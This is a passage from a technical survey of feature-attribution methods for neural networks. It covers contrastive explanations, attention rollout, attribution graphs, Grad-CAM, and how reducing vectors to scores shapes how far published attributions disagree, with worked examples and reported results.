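| Token B | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.21 |

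Token A ranks first when tokens are scored by their effect on the log-probability, because it has a large effect while the target is still very unlikely. Token B ranks first when the score uses the probability instead, because its effect comes later, when the target is already likely.

Numerical error may also explain some of the disagreement. Integrated gradients scores should add up to the difference between the model's output at the real input and at the starting point. For OLMoE's logits, the sum missed that difference by a median of 47 per cent, even with 200 steps. Much of this error arose because the model switches between sub-networks along the path, and the gradient does not capture the resulting jumps in output. Computing the same score twice with different numbers of steps would show how much of the disagreement comes from numerical error.

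Despite the large gap, the rankings beat random rankings for 91 per cent of the target tokens in Nguyen's deletion test. But two teams that both report integrated gradients for the same output token could name different top inputs because one chose the probability and the other the log-probability.

### Asking why one output and not another

A language model's choice of a word depends on grammar, meaning and tone, among other things, and a score for that word mixes the evidence for all of them. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last token of a prompt, which here is "from". That token explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why the word is "barking".

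Comparing "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", while comparing it with "walking" highlights "stop". Both alternatives also end in "-ing", so the evidence for the ending largely cancels out. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies the same approach to classifiers to identify which label a feature is useful for, and against which other label.

Yin and Neubig adapted three methods. In each, q(target) − q(alternative) replaces the model's output q(target):

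- The contrastive gradient norm is the L1 norm of the gradient of the difference.
- Contrastive gradient times input is the dot product of that gradient with the embedding.
- Contrastive erasure sets a token's embedding to zero and measures how far the difference falls.

Subtracting the two outputs before scoring gives the same result as subtracting their finished scores for the dot product and for erasure, but not for a norm. If the gradients for the target and the alternative are (3, 4) and (4, 3), each has an L1 norm of 7, so subtracting the norms gives 0, but the norm of the difference is 2. A norm also ignores the sign of the difference, so "barking" against "crying" gets the same scores as "crying" against "barking".

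They tested the methods on pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a collection in which one word makes a sentence grammatical or not. In "Katherine can't help herself", the name determines that the last word is "herself" and not "himself". They used simple rules to mark the deciding word, then checked how high each method ranked it. The mean reciprocal rank measures this, and is 1 if the marked word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table averages their results over 11 kinds of sentence pair, with the plain score first and the contrastive score second.

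| | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Contrastive scoring improved every average, but most of the gains were small, and several methods barely beat random scores, which do fairly well because the prompts are short. For GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient times input did worse than the plain version on 8 of the 11 kinds of pair.

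On GPT-2, contrast helped both gradient methods on all seven kinds of pair in which the deciding word was on average about two or more tokens before the target. It hurt both methods on all four kinds in which that word was usually right before the target. On one of these four, which tests whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", gradient times input fell from 0.983 to 0.603.

The plain score tends to be highest for the last token, which probably explains much of this. The result is correct when the last token happens to be the deciding word. Two of the four kinds of pair are also poor tests, because sentences such as "Many people have" contain two clues, "many" and "people". Ferrando and colleagues left both kinds out of their own experiments for this reason.

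They also applied contrastive scores to a task with a longer context. Given a prompt such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the model should choose "Evelyn" over "Lee", and the marked word is the earlier "Evelyn". With GPT-2 XL, the contrastive gradient norm scored 0.829 on this task, while contrastive gradient times input scored 0.131, well below the 0.239 that random scores achieved. Both start from the same gradient of the same contrast, so even with a good contrast, one still has to choose a reduction.

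ALTI-Logit scored a perfect 1.0 on the same task. It also did best on sentences in which a verb agrees with a noun about 16 tokens back, scoring 0.625 compared with 0.489 for the gradient norm. But the gradient norm did better on two other kinds of sentence, including one that tests which verbs need a living subject.

All these tests assume that a model relies on the word a grammar rule picks out. GPT-2 could have reached the right answer in some other way, and an accurate attribution would then have scored badly.

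Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with gradient times input, and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. With erasure they were right 63.1 per cent of the time, and with contrastive erasure 64.6 per cent.

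The students found contrastive explanations useful more often than plain ones, but they guessed GPT-2's choice of word only about 1.5 points more accurately with them. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, which is when a developer would most want an explanation, the students guessed its choice 52.3 per cent of the time with either contrastive method, hardly better than chance.

### Why a single logit is partly arbitrary

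There is also a mathematical reason to prefer contrasts. Only differences between logits affect a language model's behaviour, so part of every logit has no effect. We can see this by adding any vector u, with as many entries as the hidden state y, to every unembedding vector.

1. The logit of output i changes from w_i · y to (w_i + u) · y = z_i + u · y. The extra term can vary between prompts, but for a given prompt it is the same for every output.
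2. The probability of output i becomes e^(z_i + u · y) / Σ_j e^(z_j + u · y). The factor e^(u · y) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and leaves p_i. Every probability is unchanged, for every prompt.
3. Token t's contribution to the logit of i changes from w_i · c_t to w_i · c_t + u · c_t. The extra term generally differs from token to token, so the ranking can change.
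4. Token t's contribution to the difference between outputs i and k is (w_i + u − w_k − u) · c_t. The two copies of u cancel, and the contribution stays the same.

The same argument applies to gradients, with J_t in place of the contribution vectors, and therefore to Semantic Scope. Gradients of the log-probability and the probability are unaffected, because the average they subtract also shifts by u.

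In the example with A = (−3, 4), B = (4, 1) and C = (3, 3), the target's unembedding vector is (1, 0), and the tokens rank B, C, A by their contributions to its logit. Adding u = (−2, 0) to every unembedding vector changes the target's to (−1, 0). The target's logit falls from 4 to −4 and the alternative's from 0.4 to −7.6, so the target still leads by 3.6, and the probabilities don't change. But A, B and C now contribute 3, −4 and −3 to the target's logit, so they rank A, C, B. Their contributions to the target's lead are still 1.3, 0.8 and 1.5.

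When the contribution vectors are linearly independent, the earlier proof gives a direction v for any ranking, and setting u = v − w_i turns the target's unembedding vector into v. Two models could therefore assign identical probabilities to every text and still give opposite rankings for the same logit. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every choice of u.

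This also affects DecompX, because we can add the same vector to the output weights of every label. Suppose a word adds 2 to the logit for "positive" and 3 to the logit for "negative". Its DecompX score for "positive" is 2, which looks like support, but the word makes "negative" more likely relative to "positive". Subtracting one label's scores from the other's fixes this with almost no extra computation, because DecompX already computes both. The "or bolted" example avoids this problem to the extent that it relies on the difference between the scores for contradiction and entailment.

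### Choosing the alternative

The alternative chosen for a contrast can determine the attribution, as "crying" and "walking" did in the dog example. An alternative that the model would never have produced is a poor choice. For example, comparing "barking" with "the" would mostly highlight the evidence for a verb ending in "-ing" again.

Similar alternatives tend to give similar explanations, so the exact choice of alternative matters less. Yin and Neubig computed contrastive explanations for common target words against the 10,000 most frequent tokens, then grouped the alternatives by how similar their explanations were. When the target was "he", female pronouns formed one group. When it was "black", other colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "Italian" formed another. An analyst can therefore choose a kind of alternative and check that several alternatives of that kind give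 the same answer.

If there is no obvious alternative, the log-probability compares the target with all the alternatives, weighted by how likely they are. This avoids choosing one, but it again mixes different kinds of evidence.

A single token can also represent a meaning poorly. A model can word the same answer in several ways that begin with different tokens, and answers with opposite meanings can begin with the same token. Abbasi and colleagues found a related problem in tests of whether words agree in number. They applied the output layer of the model RoBERTa to each input token's own hidden state and read off the logit of a chosen word. The scores for "plural", the word that names the distinction, matched the grammatical evidence better than the scores for the correct answer, the word the model had to fill in.

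Comparing groups of tokens is a partial remedy. Let P(S) be the total probability of a set of tokens S that express one meaning, and P(S') the total for a set S' that express another. The direction for log P(S) − log P(S') is the average unembedding vector of S minus that of S', with each token weighted by its probability within its set. Adding u to every unembedding vector moves both averages by u, so their difference stays the same and the score avoids the problem above. But someone still has to list the tokens, and a list of next tokens can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same word.

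## Reducing before or after combining layers, heads and positions

A contrastive gradient norm depends on whether we subtract the two outputs before or after taking the norm. The same choice comes up inside a model, where a token usually affects a hidden state through several attention heads, layers or paths. A method can combine these effects before or after reducing them to one number.

Suppose token D contributes (3, 4) through one head and (−3, −3) through another, while token E contributes (2, 0) through each.

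| | Sum of the norms | Norm of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| D | 9.24 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

D ranks first if we take the norms and then add them, but E ranks first if we add the vectors and then take the norm. D's contribution through the second head cancels almost all of its contribution through the first, which reduces the norm of the sum but doesn't affect the sum of the norms.

Taking absolute values, keeping only positive values, or taking maxima causes the same problem. Signed dot products with a fixed direction avoid it because the dot product of a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the scores are the same whether the reduction comes before or after the summing.

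To find how a token changed the hidden state, we should add the vectors before taking the norm. Summing the norms is more useful for finding tokens that several heads process in opposite ways, which adding the vectors first would hide.

### Attention heads

Maiorca and colleagues measured how much it matters whether heads are reduced before or after they are combined. For a single layer, they took each head's part of the Jacobian and divided the norm of the parts' sum by the sum of their norms. This ratio can be below 1 even when no head cancels any part of another. For example, four vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another have a sum of length 2, which gives a ratio of 0.5. The researchers therefore compared each ratio with the value it would have if the heads' parts were at right angles. The last column of the table shows how closely the two orders agree on the ranking of tokens.

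| Model | Measured ratio | Ratio for heads at right angles | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.387 | 0.423 | 0.978 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.216 | 0.258 | 0.960 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.283 | 0.295 | 0.975 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.382 | 0.392 | 0.979 |

The measured ratios are between 3 and 17 per cent below the values for right angles, so the heads cancel slightly. The rankings hardly change, probably because the ratio is similar for most tokens, and shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change their order. The researchers calculated these figures with the attention weights held fixed. When they also counted each token's effect on the attention weights, the rank correlations were still at least 0.954.

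Qwen2.5-0.5B is also the model in which the attention statistic and the Jacobian scores had a rank correlation of only 0.635. One difference is that the attention statistic adds norms over heads, while the Jacobian scores add the heads before taking a norm. Given the 0.978 in the table, this probably explains little of the disagreement between the scores.

The result applies only to overall size. Suppose a token contributes (1, 5, 0) through one head and (−1, 0, 5) through another. These vectors are almost at right angles, and their sum has a length of 7.07, compared with 7.21 if they were exactly at right angles. But if the target's unembedding vector is (1, 0, 0), the first head raises the logit by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. Adding the absolute effects of the two heads on the logit gives the token a score of 2, although its combined effect is zero.

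### Layers and attention rollout

Layers are harder to combine than heads because each one transforms what the previous one produced. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple method called attention rollout, which uses only the attention weights:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights over all heads.
2. Mix the resulting matrix half and half with the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. An average weight of 0.4 becomes 0.2, and every position gets an extra 0.5 for itself.
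3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers. Each entry of the product adds up every path from one input token to one final position, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

For example, suppose a language model has a two-token input. The first position can attend only to itself, and the second always divides its attention equally between the two. After step 2, the second position has a weight of 0.25 on the first and 0.75 on itself. Over two layers, the two paths from the second position to the first token have weights of 0.25 × 1 and 0.75 × 0.25, which add up to about 0.44.

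Over six layers, the first token's share grows to 0.82, although the attention was equal throughout. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias towards early tokens. For models that read only from left to right, they recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before using rollout. Their own experiments used models without this restriction.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. For comparison, it replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout.

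Attention flow, a second method in the same paper, treats the weights as capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token. A single path therefore carries its smallest weight instead of the product of its weights. At the last layer, attention flow did about as well as rollout (0.70), but at the third layer it reached 0.70 while rollout reached 0.51.

These results did not carry over well to larger models. On a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, rollout's rank correlation with gradient scores was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw weights. In Modarressi and colleagues' work on GlobEnc, rollout's correlations on BERT were −0.24 for film reviews, −0.05 for natural language inference and 0.13 for hate speech.

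Researchers still use rollout, but they make more limited claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets it as describing how attention spreads information, not how the hidden states change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout does not separate classes, because it estimates what reaches the final state regardless of which class scores highest.

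### What rollout loses between layers

GlobEnc and ALTI replace the attention weights with better scores but still combine the layers by rollout. They therefore reduce each vector to a number in every layer, before the next layer has used it. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of (4, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B, and the next layer uses only the second entry. By norm, A accounts for 80 per cent of the hidden state, and rollout passes that share on even though nothing from A gets through the next layer.

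DecompX avoids this by carrying whole vectors through all the layers and reducing them only at the end. To isolate the effect, Modarressi and colleagues removed DecompX's classification head and added feed-forward layers to GlobEnc. They say the two methods then differ only in whether they pass on vectors or norms. Both produce one number per token that doesn't depend on the label. The table shows the AOPC (higher is better).

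| | Film reviews | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms in each layer, then rollout | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| Whole vectors, then one norm | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

Whole vectors did better on three datasets, by 0.03 to 0.06, but worse on film reviews, by 0.04. The film review result does not fit the paper's conclusion that the benefit is clear.

Other choices mattered more than whether a method used rollout. Restoring DecompX's classification head helped more on every dataset than using whole vectors did on any of them. ALTI, which uses rollout but starts from distances instead of norms, beat both rows on film reviews and HateXplain. I would therefore choose a method first by how it reduces the final vectors, then by how it combines layers.

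### Paths in an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) keep far more of the model's internal structure in *Circuit Tracing*. They approximate the feed-forward layers with features, most of which are inactive on any one prompt. They then draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the approximation errors and the likely output tokens. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. With attention weights and normalisation factors frozen, these effects are linear and signed, and the edges entering a feature add up to its input.

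Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rank the nodes by a score called influence, which they compute in four steps:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value.
2. Divide each edge by the sum of all edges entering the same node, so that the inputs of every node add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
3. Multiply the edges along each path and add up all the paths between each pair of nodes. This is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
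4. Add up each node's influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

They keep the top nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Like rollout, the calculation multiplies positive shares along each path and adds the products, so no path can cancel another. Suppose feature F is the only input to features G and H. G adds 3 to the target's logit, H subtracts 3, and a separate feature K adds 2.

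| | Net effect on the logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| F, through G and H | 0 | 3/8 + 3/8 = 0.75 |
| K | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

F has three times the influence of K, even though K accounts for the whole logit and switching F off would leave the logit unchanged (G and H would both stop). If the signs had been kept, F would have scored zero, and pruning might then have removed it while leaving G and H in the graph without a cause. Absolute values are therefore safer for deciding what to show, but they are poor for ranking prompt tokens by how much they promoted an output, because a token in F's position would come first.

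Opposing paths of this kind may be uncommon. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph and recorded the change in the features that depend on it. Influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of these changes, and in the three examples they plot, few features had a large influence and no effect. In a similar test, influence predicted the total change in the model's output better than direct edges or activations did. Neither test measures the direction of an effect, so a score could do well on both and still treat every suppressing feature as a supporting one.

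The pruned graph can still show that direction. In the paper's example about Michael Jordan's sport, features related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Someone who reads only the influence ranking misses this information.

Later papers treat signs differently. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, uses the same absolute values and normalisation for pruning. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies language model failures, builds graphs with signed edges.

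*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) ranks individual weights by absolute attribution and cautions that such a ranking can select connections with opposing effects. Removing two opposing connections together may change the output less than removing either one alone. Even so, in the paper's experiments, setting the 10,000 top-ranked weights to zero increased the model's loss more than removing random weights from the same matrices in 16 of 18 conditions.

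### Locations and layers in images

In image classifiers, averaging over locations too early can remove information that distinguishes the classes. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole image to get one weight per channel. It then multiplies the activations at each location by these weights, sums over the channels and replaces negative totals with zero.

Suppose a channel responds to fur and has an activation of 1 on both a cat and a dog. The gradient of the score for "tiger cat" is 3 at the cat and −1 at the dog. Multiplying the gradient by the activation at each location gives scores of 3 and −1, which separates the animals. Averaging the gradient over the two locations first gives 1, so both animals get a score of 1.

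Rebuffi and colleagues use this to explain why Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer and fails at earlier ones. After averaging, every location has the same gradient vector, so only the activations can distinguish locations. Activations in the last layer already differ by class, but those in earlier layers often respond to both cats and dogs. In networks that average over the image right after the last convolutional layer, that layer's gradient is already the same at every location, so Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing.

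At most layers of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did worse in the pointing game than always choosing the centre of the image, which is right 69.6 per cent of the time. At its best layer it was right 90.3 per cent of the time.

Adding heatmaps from several layers can also weaken class information, especially after taking absolute values. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, changed Grad-CAM to take absolute values before summing the channels. They then compared the heatmaps for the most and least likely classes, as Rebuffi and colleagues had done, but with a rank correlation based on the outlines in each heatmap.

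| Heatmap for VGG-16 | Correlation between the two classes |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last block of layers | 0.03 |
| With absolute values, last block | 0.69 |
| With absolute values, four earlier blocks | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| With absolute values, summed over layers | 0.92 |

Taking absolute values causes most of the damage, raising the correlation from 0.03 to 0.69 within a single block. Summing over layers raises the correlation further by adding heatmaps from early layers that mostly show object outlines. FullGrad, a published method that takes absolute values and sums over layers, had a correlation of 0.48.

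The pointing game gave a similar result. Khakzar and colleagues ran it on images with several kinds of object, then repeated it using the top class's heatmap for every object. A method that separates classes should do much worse the second time. Grad-CAM's accuracy fell from 74.1 to 48.9 per cent, while that of the version summed over layers fell only from 58.1 to 56.2. The summed version's heatmaps therefore probably pointed to the same object whichever class they were meant to explain.

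Combining layers can improve accuracy. When Rebuffi and colleagues combined heatmaps from the linear approximation method, which keeps a separate gradient for each location, accuracy on difficult images rose from 81.9 to 83.8 per cent for ResNet-50 and from 74.5 to 77.4 per cent for VGG-16. They tried four ways of weighting the layers, most of which gave more weight to later layers, where class information is stronger. For several other methods, including NormGrad, even the best weighted combination did worse than the best single layer.

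### Ranking by size and checking by sum

A method can also use both orders for different purposes. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explains the uncertainty of classifiers that can assign probability to a set of answers without dividing it among them. For a question with options A to D, such a classifier might assign 0.1 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to the set {B, C}. The probability of C is then between 0.1 and 0.9. The method attributes the width of this range, 0.8, to the input tokens.

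The width for C is the total probability of all sets that contain C and at least one other option. If a token moves 0.2 of probability from {B, C} to {A, C}, the width stays the same, so the token should get no credit. When the researchers attribute the sets separately, they add a token's contributions over the sets before taking a norm, so the two changes cancel. Taking the norms first would have given this token a high score.

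After that step, each token has one vector of contributions. The paper ranks tokens by the norm of this vector. It checks the calculation by adding up the signed entries of all the tokens and comparing the total with the difference in width between the real prompt and a set of reference prompts. So a token with the contributions (0.3, −0.3) scores 0.42 in the ranking but adds nothing to the total.

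The ranking of tokens can look reliable even when the total is wrong. When Achara and colleagues repeated the calculation with more samples in four constructed cases, the ranking barely changed (median rank correlation 0.995). But the signed total missed the difference in width by a median of 0.065, well above their tolerance of 0.01. With zero vectors as the reference, the rank correlation was 0.984 and the median error was 0.64, on a scale where width runs from 0 to 1. Even a correct total doesn't show that the individual contributions are correct, because their errors can cancel in the sum.

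On 100 medical exam questions per model, zeroing the top-ranked token's embedding changed the width more than zeroing random tokens' embeddings did, by 0.038 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.045 in Llama 2 7B. This test measures the absolute change, so it suits a ranking by norm, but neither shows whether a token raised or lowered the model's uncertainty. Summing each token's own entries with their signs would show this with almost no extra computation, since the check on the total already uses those entries.

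## How much published attributions disagree

People who use attributions often run several methods on one prediction and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from three US companies in technology and finance. Of these, 22 said they almost always compared methods this way, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The interviewees described several kinds of disagreement. Twenty-one relied most on the set of top features, usually the first five to ten. Nineteen objected when a top feature's sign differed between explanations. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another. Eighteen objected when the top features came in a different order, and 16 also looked at the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

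The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision:

| | Income | Debt | Age | Job | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 5 | −4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Second method | 4 | −5 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Ranking the features by size and taking the top three gives these results:

| Measure | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both lists contain | 1 |
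| Sign agreement | The same, but the signs must match | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but the positions must match | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Signs and positions must both match | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over chosen features, here all five | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.8 |

One pair of explanations can therefore agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure.

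### Tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients. KernelSHAP estimates the average effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the other features, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They tested the methods on records of 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, with seven features), 1,000 loan applications with 20 features, news sentences and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to an image network.

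For a neural network trained on COMPAS, most of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some defendants. Feature agreement over the top five looked better, but there are only seven features, so any two sets of five share at least three, and random sets share 71 per cent of their members on average.

On news sentences, the researchers compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict. Moving the first of 11 words to last place shifts all the others up by one, which reduces rank agreement from 1 to 0 even though the set of words is the same. Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient times input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 expected by chance.

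The highest and lowest rank correlations were both for photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of an image, had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Most such comparisons change the method and the reduction together. In the news classifier, each word's embedding has 300 entries, so its gradient also has 300 entries, which have to be reduced to one score. LIME gives each word a single score directly. If LIME and a gradient score disagree, the cause could be LIME's masking of words, the reduction of the gradient, or both.

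This problem does not arise with the tabular data, because each feature is a single number and needs no sum or norm. The gradient methods then differ mainly in whether they multiply by the input. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but every pairing across these two groups disagreed strongly. This held for both logistic regression and the neural network.

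### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68 per cent of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They could then pick the explanation they would rely on, and they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and gradient times input 7.0 per cent of the time.

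Few of their reasons concerned the prediction at hand. A third were about the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and 23 per cent were about a habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Another 32 per cent were that one explanation matched intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut is usually something the developer did not expect the model to use.

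Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used other metrics. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent use ad hoc rules or are unsure, comes from these 14 people, so it is a rough estimate.

### One set of attributions, two reductions

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) computed attributions for every entry of each word's embedding. They then reduced the same numbers to one score per word in two ways, by their mean and by their L2 norm, so only the reduction differed. For gradient times input, the mean ranks words exactly as the dot product does, because it is the dot product divided by the number of entries.

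They judged the results by consistency between languages. The models were multilingual versions of BERT and a related model, XLM-R, trained on the inference dataset MNLI. The test has four steps:

1. Score the words of an English sentence pair and of its translation.
2. Match each English word with its counterparts in the translation.
3. Add up the counterparts' scores for each English word.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the English scores and these sums.

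The table shows the average correlations for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French when the attributions explain the score of the predicted label.

| Attribution | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Layer activations | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The choice of reduction moves gradient times input from nearly the bottom of the table to the top. LIME, which has no vector to reduce, scored 0.04.

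The third and fourth rows help explain the difference. Both almost certainly start from the same gradient, because guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLU activations, which these models do not use. Their results are also identical in all of the paper's tests when both use the L2 norm. Averaging the signed entries gives 0.00, while averaging their absolute values (the L1 norm divided by a constant) gives 0.57. Switching from L1 to L2 changes almost nothing, so cancellation between positive and negative entries seems to cause most of the gap, rather than the type of norm.

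Zaman and Belinkov conclude that gradient times input with the L2 norm gives the most faithful explanations. One reason to doubt this is that the L2 norm of layer activations, in the last row, has the second-highest score, even though activations do not depend on which output is under study. A norm could therefore score well on this test by tracking any property of words that survives translation, such as rarity or length, even if that property had little to do with the predicted label.

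Deletion tests on the English sentences showed much smaller differences between the reductions. For gradient times input, the L2 norm had better comprehensiveness than the mean (0.315 against 0.295) and better sufficiency (0.248 against 0.281). When the attributions explained the model's loss instead of the label's score, the mean had better comprehensiveness (0.307 against 0.298). The researchers blame the small differences on noise from unnatural inputs.

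They also compared the scores with words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. The L2 norm raised average precision from 0.395 to 0.651 for gradient times input and from 0.473 to 0.633 for integrated gradients. The highlights have no sign, so this comparison favours unsigned scores such as the L2 norm.

The choice of aggregation method can matter much less once each token has a single score. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) pools token scores into one score for each worked example in a prompt. Taking the maximum instead of the sum did not change the overall trend for any of the methods the paper compares.

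### How the measure affects the result

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared five attribution methods and attention scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. For DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, almost all the correlations were weak. For one sentence from a film review, the average correlation was 0.01, although nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically" and the heatmaps looked alike.

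Rank correlation gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with a seven-word sentence:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Second method | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

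Both methods single out "great" and agree on the order of the six pairs that include it. They rank all 15 pairs of the other six words in opposite order, so Kendall's correlation is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99.

Jukić and colleagues therefore recommend Pearson's correlation, which was higher than Kendall's for nearly every pair of methods they tested. On DistilBERT, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, a related method, had Kendall correlations of 0.29 to 0.42 and Pearson correlations of 0.54 to 0.71. But the two measures are on different scales. On one dataset, the Pearson correlation was 0.58 and the Kendall correlation was 0.36. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.58 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.39. Attribution scores are not normally distributed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests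 that much of the increase comes from the change of scale.

Less similar methods still disagreed under Pearson's correlation. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.27 on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson's correlation and found similar results. Rank correlation therefore probably exaggerates the disagreement but is not its main cause. Pearson's correlation can also understate the disagreement, because a single word with a very high score can hide differences among the rest.

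Comparing only the top words leaves out the unimportant ones, but requires choosing how many to keep. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, tested six methods on DistilBERT and an inference task. Their measure, agreement@k, is the share of methods that select a word, averaged over all the words that at least one method selects. For two methods it runs from 0.5, when they share no words, to 1, when they select the same words. If each selects four words and they share two, the result is 4/6, or 0.67.

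With a fixed k, LIME and Partition SHAP, which both mask words, agreed most. Every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient times input was among those that agreed least. Kamp and colleagues then let k vary by selecting each word whose score was above the sentence average and higher than both neighbours' scores. This rule selected an average of 4.5 words per sentence for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while people had highlighted four on average.

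The adaptive rule mainly helped the two methods that had agreed least. Compared with a fixed k of 1, it raised agreement by 0.10 for gradient times input and 0.01 for integrated gradients. Compared with a fixed k of 4, the gains were 0.02 and 0.01, and there was no gain above k = 5. Selecting more words also raises agreement by chance. In a 21-word sentence, the average length here, the expected agreement is 0.56 between two random sets of four words and 0.57 between random sets of four and seven words. The adaptive rule is a sensible way to avoid a badly chosen k, but these results are weak evidence that it uncovers hidden agreement.

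### Which methods agree, and why

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, sort methods by what they measure.

| Group | Examples | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Response to a small change |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input | Approximate effect compared with a built-in reference, often zero |
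| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Effect compared with a chosen reference |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Effect compared with the average over many references |

In one study, researchers trained networks on artificial data in which each feature had a known effect, then correlated each feature's scores with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. Shapley-based methods did consistently well, as did reference-based methods that used the average input as the reference. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but worse on nonlinear ones. The plain gradient's scores had correlations near zero with the true effects of continuous features and negative correlations with those of some categorical features.

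But the plain gradient did very well on another task, in which only ten of 20 features affected the output. When the effects were linear, ranking features by gradient size separated the relevant ones from the rest almost perfectly. Several methods that had done well on the first task were noticeably worse at this one.

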